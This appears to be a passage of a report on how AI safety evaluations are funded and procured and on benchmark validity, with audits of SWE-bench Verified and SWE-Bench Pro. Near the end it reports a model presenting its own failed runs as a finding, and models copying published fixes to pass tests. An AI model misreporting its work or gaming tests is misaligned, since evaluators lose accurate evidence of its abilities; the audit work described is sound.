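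The AI Safety Fund puts some distance between AI companies and the tests they pay for. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropies in late 2023, and it has received more than $10 million. In 2025, eleven projects chosen from over 100 proposals received more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They include experimental-design benchmarks from FutureHouse and work by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, first ran the fund. When the institute began winding down in 2025, the Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over, leaving the fund less independent of them.

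### Government contracts

The UK government put £5 million into a Challenge Fund, through which the AI Security Institute awards grants of up to £200,000 per project for research on open questions. The Institute has mostly used contracts for tests it needs for its own work, and the early ones were small. In January 2024 it hired Pattern Labs, a security company, without a competition, for cyber evaluation and advisory work. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed the contract at £195,434 and raised the value by 50% in April, to £293,151.

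A second contract with Pattern Labs that September was worth £459,000 over nine months. The Institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ordered a plan for a suite of tests, the tests themselves, and advice on using them. The supplier also had to justify in writing why the suite was comprehensive and why each test was a robust measure of the capability it tested (DSIT, 2024). Few of the programmes described so far required an argument for validity. Because the supplier writes that argument, officials need enough expertise to find its flaws.

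DSIT also paid Grey Swan, another security company, £440,000 for hacking exercises that would be kept private, including a sequence that simulates a complete attack. The largest British contract, worth £5 million, went to the research organisation Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the organisation beat seventeen other bidders, and the contract was worth twice the initial estimate. Quality counted for 70 percent of the decision, price for 20 and social value for 10. The notice describes research and evaluations without listing particular tests, so the department was paying for a team's time as much as for a product.

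American officials chose a still looser arrangement. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, held an open competition for help testing what models can do in chemistry and biology. The work could include new benchmarks, or automated tasks with data on how long human experts take to do them. In August, NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) named five suppliers: Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. They share a framework capped at $3 million, which lasts one year and can be extended by a year up to four times.

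None of the five earned anything just by being selected. Each has a *basic ordering agreement*, which sets the terms for future purchases when the buyer does not yet know how much it will want or at what price. The government then orders work one piece at a time. This lets the agency change what it orders as models improve, but a supplier with no guaranteed orders has little reason to keep a team waiting. Federal Compass's *Commerce Award*, a contract-tracking page, lists a first order to SecureBio in October 2025 for $331,800, about 11 percent of the ceiling. Signature Science (2025) advertised laboratory studies of how much a model helps a novice and exercises in which its experts act as malicious users. The agency was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and now appears under a second new name on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence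 (CAISSI)* page.

The European Commission made the most detailed purchase. Its AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, can test general-purpose models itself but wanted outside help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of the tender at €9,080,000, in six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth pays for software and computing infrastructure for testing agents.

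The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists a series of workshops as the first task for the five risk lots. In these workshops, the contractor and the AI Office work out how harm could occur and set thresholds. The contractor then develops new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", fits existing public tests into the same framework, and writes a standard procedure for assessing the results. It also briefs officials regularly on new models and incidents, and runs more complex studies on request. If the lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million over several years, less than half of what Good Ventures gave Dawn Song's team at Berkeley for one cyberattack benchmark.

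Bids were due in August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). At least two lots have publicly named leaders. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, leads the weapons lot with SecureBio and SaferAI. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), also names GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do adversarial testing as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work, with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. That work started in January 2026 and will continue to the end of 2028.

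For its share of the weapons lot, SecureBio (2026) says it will write custom tests and measure experts' scores on them, and also deliver ready-made tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test. For the ready-made tests, the Commission is paying mainly to have an existing product fitted into its system. As with Cybench, several funders can end up paying for work related to the same test, and this is likely because there are few specialists. SecureBio has now worked for the Commission, the American agency and the AI Safety Fund, which has also funded FAR.AI and Nemesys Insights.

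### Programmes opened in 2026

Funders moved back towards grants in their 2026 calls. Schmidt Sciences, which had paid for SafeBench, invited proposals on the science of trustworthy AI by 17 May. Its *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* lists evaluations valid enough to base decisions on among its aims. The lower tier offers up to $1 million over one to three years. According to the guidance reproduced in Granted AI's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, proposals for benchmarks without a "credible validity argument" are usually uncompetitive. DSIT had asked Pattern Labs to deliver such an argument with the finished tests, whereas Schmidt Sciences wants it before awarding any money. A separate call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, offered grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

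Snorkel AI, a company that sells training and test data, has the largest headline figure for benchmarks. It launched a $3 million programme in February and has since raised its commitment to $30 million. Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort* (2026) reported the first group of projects in July, and Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* reports more than 25 benchmarks finished or under way. They test general skill at long and complex work, with no particular focus on danger. Recipients get data services, engineering and research help, but no cash, under Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions*. This help may be worth a great deal to a small academic team, but it can't pay for a graduate student or an outside security expert.

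Britain went further into procurement in August, when it opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy and test British AI technology. One of the four concerns security testing for AI agents. Salvador (2026) pointed out in *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* that the government has not committed the full sum to these four.

### How the arrangements compare

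Under a contract, the government bears the risk of specifying the wrong test. A contractor that delivers nothing usually can't expect full payment, but if it delivers exactly what the specification describes, the government owes the money even if the test is useless. The Commission's workshops are a sensible precaution because they put the risk analysis before test development. They also let the supplier help define the product it will build, so the AI Office needs its own staff who can disagree with the supplier.

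A bounty or a prize protects the buyer's money better than an ordinary grant, provided that the judges can recognise a bad test. It also limits who can take part. Someone who can risk 75 hours of unpaid work may enter a bounty, but hardly anyone could spend three years building a cyberattack benchmark without guaranteed pay. The table compares the main programmes with an ordinary grant.

| Arrangement | Who defines the test | Who bears the risk of failure | Who judges | When money moves | Who holds the tasks |
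|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant (Open Philanthropy, 2025) | Applicant, within the funder's criteria | Funder | Funder's staff, mainly on the proposal | In advance | Builder, who publishes all but a private sample |
| Bounty, AI Security Institute | Applicant, to the Institute's standard | Builder, apart from £2,000 for computing | Institute's technical staff | £2,000 after the design stage, the rest on acceptance | Depends on separate intellectual-property terms |
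| Bounty, METR | Builder, to METR's requirements | Builder | METR, after an outside test run | $200 for a specification, the rest on acceptance | METR and the builder, off the public web |
| SafeBench prize, Center for AI Safety | Entrant | Entrant, or whoever funded the work earlier | Panel of judges | After the competition | Everyone, with exceptions for dangerous material |
| Company initiative, Anthropic | Applicant, with advice from Anthropic | Depends on the deal | Anthropic's staff | Depends on the deal | No terms in the announcement |
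| Contract, European Commission | AI Office and contractor together | Contractor for non-delivery, Commission for a bad specification | AI Office | Over the life of the contract | Commission, for the new tools |
| Ordering agreement, NIST | Agency, one order at a time | Supplier for non-delivery, agency for a bad specification | Agency | Under each order, with no guaranteed total | No terms in the award notice |

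## Construct validity: whether the tasks measure the capability they name

The funder Schmidt Sciences wants a "credible validity argument", a subject psychologists have debated since the 1950s. Psychologists use the word *construct* for something that nobody can measure directly, such as a person's openness to new experience. They estimate it from the answers to many questions, each a little unreliable. An AI system's ability to hack is also a construct. Testers can count the simulated computers an agent breaks into, but they still have to argue that the count is evidence of a wider ability to hack.

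An agent that finds the hidden code in the accounting-firm task may be good at hacking, or it may have recognised a textbook weakness or succeeded only because nobody was defending the network. The more of the other explanations the task's builder can rule out, the better the score is as evidence of hacking ability.

### Kinds of validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies seven terms from psychology to tests of language models. The examples in the table are invented.

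| Kind of validity | What the builder has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a measure of the capability | A professional security tester reads the accounting-firm task and agrees that it involves hacking |
| Content | The tasks cover all the important parts of the capability | A hacking test includes finding new flaws and avoiding detection as well as guessing passwords |
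| Ecological | The conditions resemble real ones | The simulated firm has staff who notice an intruder and lock accounts |
| Predictive | Scores forecast later performance | Models with high scores in March find more flaws in real software by September, with the owners' permission |
| Convergent | Scores rise and fall with those on other tests of the same capability | Models that are good at correcting laboratory protocols are also good at planning experiments |
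| Discriminant | Scores follow tests of other capabilities less closely | Scores on a virology test track other biology scores better than they track history trivia |
| Criterion | Scores agree with an outside measure that experts already accept | Novices grow a harmless microbe more often when a higher-scoring model advises them |

These types of validity overlap, and many textbooks treat predictive validity as a form of criterion validity in which the outside measure comes later. Face validity is the easiest to obtain and the weakest. Tests of laboratory skill often have it but lack content and ecological validity. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink at the AI Security Institute, observed that most evaluations consist of short questions, although the Institute wanted to know how much a model helps a scientist plan and carry out an experiment. A model could answer every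 short question about cell culture correctly and still put the steps of a two-week experiment in an order that ruins it.

### From a score to a capability

Anyone who concludes from a test that a model is good at hacking makes two inferences. One runs from the score to skill at tasks of the same sort, and the other from that skill to what the model could do in the world. (A safety decision needs a further inference, which depends on attackers and defences as well as on the model.)

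To infer skill from a score, a benchmark builder needs a fair sample of tasks, enough attempts to estimate a margin of error, and correct scoring. The builder also has to check that the result doesn't depend on an unrelated obstacle. For example, if an agent finds the code in a hacking task but scores zero because it submits the code in the wrong format, the score isn't evidence about its hacking ability.

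Inferring real-world performance from skill on a test requires a comparison with something outside the test. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes such a comparison for an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent resolved 38 percent of a set of real software issues, as judged by tests that the projects' maintainers had written. The 95 percent confidence interval was 19 points either way, so the score was an imprecise measure even of the agent's skill. METR's staff then reviewed fifteen of the agent's submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one. The score was therefore poor evidence that the agent could finish a job, though it was fair evidence that the agent often got the core of one right.

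Two strong links can still make a weak chain. Suppose that, across many models, scores have a correlation of 0.8 with skill at tasks of the same sort, and that this skill has a correlation of 0.8 with success in real attacks (1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none). The correlation *r* between scores and real attacks then has to lie in the range

0.8 × 0.8 ± √(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.64 ± 0.36,

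which is anywhere from 0.28 to 1. A builder who has good evidence for each link separately therefore doesn't yet know how well the score predicts the outcome. Somebody has to compare the two ends.

Some builders use real jobs as tasks, so that fewer inferences separate the score from the capability. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. The Center had also given the newer models stronger scaffolds, so the rise is not due to the models alone. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index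 and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even a high score would not imply that AI could take over a whole digital profession, because the projects come with clear instructions and are fairly self-contained.

### What 445 benchmarks offered as evidence

Comparisons with the outside world are rare. Bean and colleagues, whose team included a member of the AI Security Institute, studied how benchmark builders usually defend their tests. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out papers that did not present a new benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert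 reviewers read those and kept 445.

One reviewer coded each paper with a questionnaire covering the *phenomenon* the benchmark's builders wanted to measure, the *task*, the *metric* and the *claims* they drew from the results. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

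Most of the papers, 78.2 percent, define what they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8 percent of those definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. However, the appendix lists 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would make the contested ones a majority. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, while 28.5 percent consist entirely of artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Many benchmarks, 42.6 percent, reuse material from earlier ones. Only 16.0 percent of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of them a reader can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

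Just over half of the papers (53.4 percent) offer some evidence of construct validity, though this can be as slight as a remark that the tasks are realistic. Human baselines appear in 32.4 percent. Reviewers credited 31.2 percent with a comparison to a more realistic setting, but the appendix shows that most of these were benchmarks they recorded as realistic in themselves, of which there were 119. They found only 23 benchmarks, about one in twenty of those reviewed, whose builders had compared the results with results from a more realistic setting, as METR did with its fifteen submissions.

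How far can anyone trust these shares? Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa. If *P* is the proportion of cases in which the two agree and *k* is the number of possible answers, then

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, equals 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as people picking answers at random. It averaged 0.524 over thirty questions, which the team calls moderate. Reviewers agreed well on plain facts, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available (0.939) or includes a human baseline (0.610). They agreed in 54 percent of cases on whether a paper defines the phenomenon it sets out to measure (kappa 0.073), and in 32 percent on how closely the tasks resemble real use (kappa 0.146).

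Agreement on definitions is even weaker than it looks, because two reviewers who ignored the papers and answered "yes" at random 78.2 percent of the time would still agree in about 66 percent of cases (0.782² + 0.218²). The headline shares for definitions and real-world tasks are therefore rough guides at best. The disagreement should also worry funders, because grant reviewers have to make the same judgements. If specialists with a shared questionnaire can't agree on whether a finished paper defines what it measures, one reviewer's opinion on whether a proposal does so is weak evidence.

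The sample also omits many of the tests that matter most for safety, including unpublished government tests and company benchmarks released without peer review.

### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings. Several of them apply directly to tests of dangerous capabilities.

1. *Define the phenomenon.* Builders should state what they exclude, and measure separate parts separately. A single hacking score conceals whether a model is good at getting in or at staying hidden.
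2. *Measure only the phenomenon.* About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1 percent) require a particular output format, which can itself defeat a model. Builders can test that skill alone, or let the model try again.
3. *Build a representative set of tasks.* Random or stratified sampling is better than convenience. Problems from an examination that bans calculators, for example, have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so they reveal little about how a model copes with harder numbers.
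4. *Acknowledge the limits of reused material.* Anyone who adapts an old benchmark should document the changes and compare scores on the two versions.
5. *Prepare for contamination.* This means checking for it when the test is built and holding some tasks back.
6. *Use statistics to compare models.* Builders should justify the number of tasks and report uncertainty for every main score.
7. *Analyse the errors.* If models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon, the test needs repair.
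8. *Justify construct validity.* Builders should explain each step from the definition to the tasks, the scoring and the final claim, and compare the test with existing ones.

Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every item, but they suggest that builders publish the completed checklist and explain each omission. A funder could easily make this a condition of a grant. GSM8K meets part of the checklist. Its builders wrote new problems, defined them clearly and reported variation between runs, but published no analysis of errors and held back no tasks. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for school mathematics but are more cautious about treating a high score as evidence of general logical reasoning. A builder can follow much of this advice and still learn nothing about criterion validity, since a carefully defined, sampled and analysed set of hacking puzzles may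 have no relation to real attacks.

### Measuring validity with statistics

Convergent and discriminant validity are the easiest kinds to quantify, because they concern correlations between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns's 2025 master's thesis at Oxford, attempts this. Kearns explains that a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on another. But if its mathematics scores follow its geography trivia scores just as closely, nobody has shown that the tests measure mathematics in particular. They may all measure a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

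The usual tool is a *latent factor model*. Let *x* be the list of one AI model's scores on many tests, and let *f* be a shorter list of its hidden capabilities. The statistician assumes that

*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *e* is error and *L* is a table of *loadings*, numbers that show how strongly each test depends on each capability. Two mathematics tests have convergent validity if both have positive loadings on the same capability. They have discriminant validity if the geography test's loading on that capability is clearly smaller. A computer estimates *L* from the scores of a large population of models.

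Larger language models do better at nearly everything, so the strongest "capability" the method finds may reflect little more than the number of parameters. In a 2024 study that Kearns reviews, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found that one general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores. Kearns tried to correct for the effect of size by making each capability depend partly on the logarithm of the model's size, and by replacing the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, since scores can't go below zero or above 100 percent.

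Kearns used results from a public leaderboard on nineteen sets of reasoning puzzles known as BIG-Bench Hard. The ordinary method, with a straight line and no size term, produced one dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the variation the tests share. The new method, with an S-shaped curve and a size term, split this into two large factors with 41 and 36 percent, and a third with 14. The curve seems to account for most of this apparent progress towards separate, recognisable capabilities, although Kearns credits it to the separation of size from capability. A version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The size term did improve the fit once Kearns took the number of estimated quantities into account.

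Kearns also tested the method's predictions by leaving out one set of puzzles at a time, estimating capabilities from the other eighteen, and predicting the best models' scores on the missing set. The method's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the leading alternative and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. It was more accurate than the leading alternative on twelve of the nineteen sets, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). About 70 percent of the improvement came from a single set, on temporal sequences.

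Much of a benchmark's results may reflect general ability rather than the capability the benchmark is named for. Someone who pays for a new hacking benchmark should want to know whether it reveals more about hacking than a model's scores on ordinary programming and mathematics tests do. A benchmark that adds nothing to those scores could still predict danger, if danger also rises with general ability, but the funder would have paid a lot for information that already exists.

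Statistics of this kind also can't establish what a factor represents. If every hacking test in a collection leaves out human defenders, the tests' scores may agree closely and still all be wrong in the same way about performance on real networks.

### Two models with equal scores

Models with similar combined benchmark scores can differ in how well they do real work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models real tasks from its own office and grades the results against the standard it expects of its employees. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the office tasks, 17 points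 behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models she tested met the employee standard on any task.

In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked each piece of work against a list of requirements. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. They warn that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean a model is 65 percent of the way to that point, because it may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Even if the rest of the reasoning in such a report were excellent, the employer would still have to throw out the conclusion.

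Chance is one of several possible explanations for the 17-point gap. The October round had six models and eleven tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round was of similar size, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure), the standard error of the average difference would be 30/√11, or about 9 points. A gap of 17 would then be a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but too weak for a funder to rely on heavily. The index also has a margin of error, which Epoch began estimating with a new statistical method two weeks before the comparison, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

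Another explanation is that a combined index can give the same total to models with different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found this in the preceding versions of the two models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Anyone using the total to predict which model was better at programming would have picked the wrong one. Yet those two models had tied at 65 percent on Epoch's office work in October, so models with different strengths do not necessarily perform differently at work.

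Epoch's office work may also be an unusual standard for testing models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of professional work, although they called it bad at software engineering. Their 206 tasks come from fields such as chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity, while Epoch's include graphic design and research planning. Both tests have a good claim to ecological validity, yet different models rank first on them. "Real work" is too broad a construct for one test to measure, and "hacking" probably is too.

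Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task is sensible if the purpose is to track what AI can't yet do, but it means the finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks remained.

The comparison shows that someone who used the index to choose a research assistant would have chosen badly, at least for Epoch's kind of research, though it doesn't show that the index is invalid. Nobody could have discovered the problem from the index alone; people who knew the job had to grade the work by hand.

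### Evidence before and after a test exists

A grant applicant has no scores to offer yet, but can still give evidence that the tasks will measure the capability they name. The most basic evidence is a definition specific enough for other experts to dispute and for the funder to compare with the finished tasks. For example, "ability to conduct cyberattacks" is too broad, but "ability to move from one ordinary employee's account to control of a mid-sized company's network, without triggering standard alarms" is specific enough.

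Applicants can also start establishing content validity at this stage. For example, an applicant could collect accounts of sixty real intrusions, have people who investigate such attacks break them into steps, and draw tasks at random from each step. A funder can then check the list of steps for omissions. Without such a list, builders tend to choose tasks that are easy to write.

In its 2023 explanation of construct validity, Open Philanthropy wanted people to ask whether someone could get a high score without having the property being measured, and whether someone who has it could get a low one. On a hacking test, a model might score high because it had memorised a solution, or a capable model might score low because of a clumsy scaffold. The applicant can also list such possibilities in advance and say how the design deals with each.

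Pilots provide the first data on whether tasks measure the intended skill. If three professionals and three novices attempt five tasks and the novices do just as well, the tasks probably don't measure professional skill. Six people can't establish much more than that. A task that separates human experts from beginners also may not separate strong models from weak ones, since different things are difficult for models than for people. Pilots are still worth running because a failed one costs a few thousand dollars and can save a few million.

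An applicant can also predict in writing which existing tests the new scores should correlate closely with, which they shouldn't, and what result would count against the benchmark. Nobody can check these predictions when they are made, but they matter later because a builder who sees the correlations first can find an explanation for almost any of them.

Once the tasks exist, the builder can run several models and read the transcripts to find out why they fail. This takes weeks and usually fits within a grant. Measuring correlations between tests requires many more models. Burnell and colleagues, whose 2023 study Kearns also reviews, analyzed 29 models and 34 tasks, and their factor model still fell short of the usual standards of fit, which they blamed on the small sample. A team that runs five models on one new benchmark can't estimate these correlations reliably, so the evidence has to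 come from a leaderboard or a testing institute that collects scores from many models over time.

Testing criterion and predictive validity requires evidence from outside the project. For cyberattack, a tester could compare scores with how well the same models attack real systems whose owners have consented. For biology, the comparison needs a laboratory trial, and developers may have replaced the models by the time it ends. The relationship between score and performance may not hold for the next generation of models. Bean and colleagues explain that once a benchmark is popular, researchers select the methods that do well on it, and scores can rise without an equal rise in the capability.

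## Faulty tasks and faulty grading

A benchmark with the right tasks can still produce wrong scores if its instructions are poor or its scoring rule misjudges the work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A benchmark has *task validity* when agents can solve its tasks if and only if they have the capability being tested. It has *outcome validity* when the grade correctly shows whether the agent solved the task.

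Audits of benchmarks keep finding the same five faults. The accounting-firm task, in which an agent hunts for a forty-character code on the third of three computers, could have any of them:

- *Overly strict tests* reject correct work over a detail that doesn't matter. The scoring program might refuse the right code because the agent added a line break.
- *Underspecified instructions* leave out something the tests require, such as the name of the file in which the agent must save the code.
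- *Low-coverage tests* check too little, so incomplete work passes. The scoring program might compare only the first four characters.
- *Misleading prompts* point the agent the wrong way, for instance by placing the code on the second computer.
- *Shortcuts* let an agent earn credit without the skill. The programmer might have left a copy of the code on the first computer.

Overly strict tests and bad instructions usually lower scores, while low-coverage tests and shortcuts raise them. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a score that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe, and one that is too high can trigger expensive, unnecessary safeguards.

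### Faults that survived human screening

The best-documented faults are in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023 that draws on twelve open-source Python projects. An agent receives a user's report of a problem and the project's code from before the repair, and has to fix the code. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and everything else still works. The project's developers wrote these tests, usually to check one particular repair.

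OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, which it treats as a risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. One faulty task required a warning in exact words that the problem report never mentioned. OpenAI published 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the old set to 33.2 percent on the new one. Easier tasks may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the faults had made the original benchmark substantially understate the models' ability.

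SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found that 82 tasks (59.4 percent) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. Of all 138, 35.5 percent had overly strict tests, 18.8 percent had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned, and 5.1 percent had other faults.

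One overly strict test concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagram-drawing tool to read *type hints*, notes that state what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who added this named a new function `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does.

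The example from sympy, a mathematics library, has underspecified instructions. One of the library's functions finds whole numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function left out *x* = 0, which is always a solution when *p* divides *a*. The library's actual fix corrected this problem and two others, and the tests cover all three. The task description covers only the missing zero, so models often fixed the problem described and still failed the tests.

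If no model could honestly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6 percent.

The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left only thirteen or fourteen more tasks for a model to solve. The benchmark could therefore measure almost no further progress, even if models were still improving quickly.

This ceiling is approximate. *SWE-Proof* (2026) later reported scores of 83.8 to 85.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 in four set-ups, and the highest of these requires passing at least ten of the 82 tasks. The auditors may have judged some tasks too harshly, or a model may pass by guessing an unstated name or remembering the published repair. OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.2 had remembered repairs when it solved 31 nearly impossible tasks. The 59.4 percent figure applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. Tasks that o3 did solve reliably can't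 have impossible tests, but they may have lax ones, which this audit was not designed to find.

### How a model can score 80.3 percent on a broken test

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks from the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs, people had verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable. The best score rose from 23.3 percent at launch to 80.3 percent eight months later.

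OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in the summer of 2026, reported a second audit. That date is based on The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, which mentions events of mid-June as past, and *One to More, More to One* (2026), which was using the audit by September.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each task several times, running the tests and checking whether the surrounding code supplied what the instructions left out. A researcher read their summaries, made the final decisions, and concluded that 200 tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark) were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, forming an opinion before they looked at the automated analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks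 (34.1 percent). In one of them, The Decoder reported, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. The company had something to gain, because its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in one independent ranking, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. But Scale AI's own staff later changed even more tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

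There are now five counts of the faults in these 731 tasks. The lowest comes from Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI auditor that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built to inspect many benchmarks by the same rules (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026).

| Audit | Tasks | Share | What it counted |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | 85 | 12% | Major faults that an AI auditor found without seeing any attempts |
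| *One to More, More to One* | 113 | 15% | Faults backed by published evidence on the individual task |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% | Tasks judged broken, out of 286 suspicious ones |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34% | Tasks judged broken, out of the same 286 |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 | 66% | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of a broken task. Of the 391 repairs, 223 changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running far more tests than it needed. Many of those tasks may already have produced correct grades. A funder who hears that some percentage of a benchmark is broken should ask what the auditors counted.

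Although 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model can still pass some of them. A model that scored 80.3 percent passed 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, since they make a task easier. They were the fault engineers named most often for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those and every sound task, that would account for only 551 passes, so at least 36 more must have come from tasks with overly strict tests or bad instructions. The model may have guessed what the tests required.

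Copying could explain the whole gap. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Nobody has shown how much of the 80.3 percent came from copying, and models' real skill had clearly grown as well. On the repaired tasks, with no internet access except to the model itself, eleven newer systems scored between 87.2 and 99.4 percent.

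Errors in both directions can also cancel out in the average score while hiding differences between models. *CodeAssay* (2026), a smaller programming benchmark, reports defects in 87 of its first 138 tasks. Repairing the tests raised the average score only from 91.0 to 91.2 percent, but it widened the gap between the best and worst models from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

### Shortcuts and the checklists against them

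The simplest shortcut is to do nothing. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38 percent of the airline tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The agent should refuse, but the scoring rule checks only that the booking database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns empty answers therefore passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o that attempted the tasks passed 35 percent of them.

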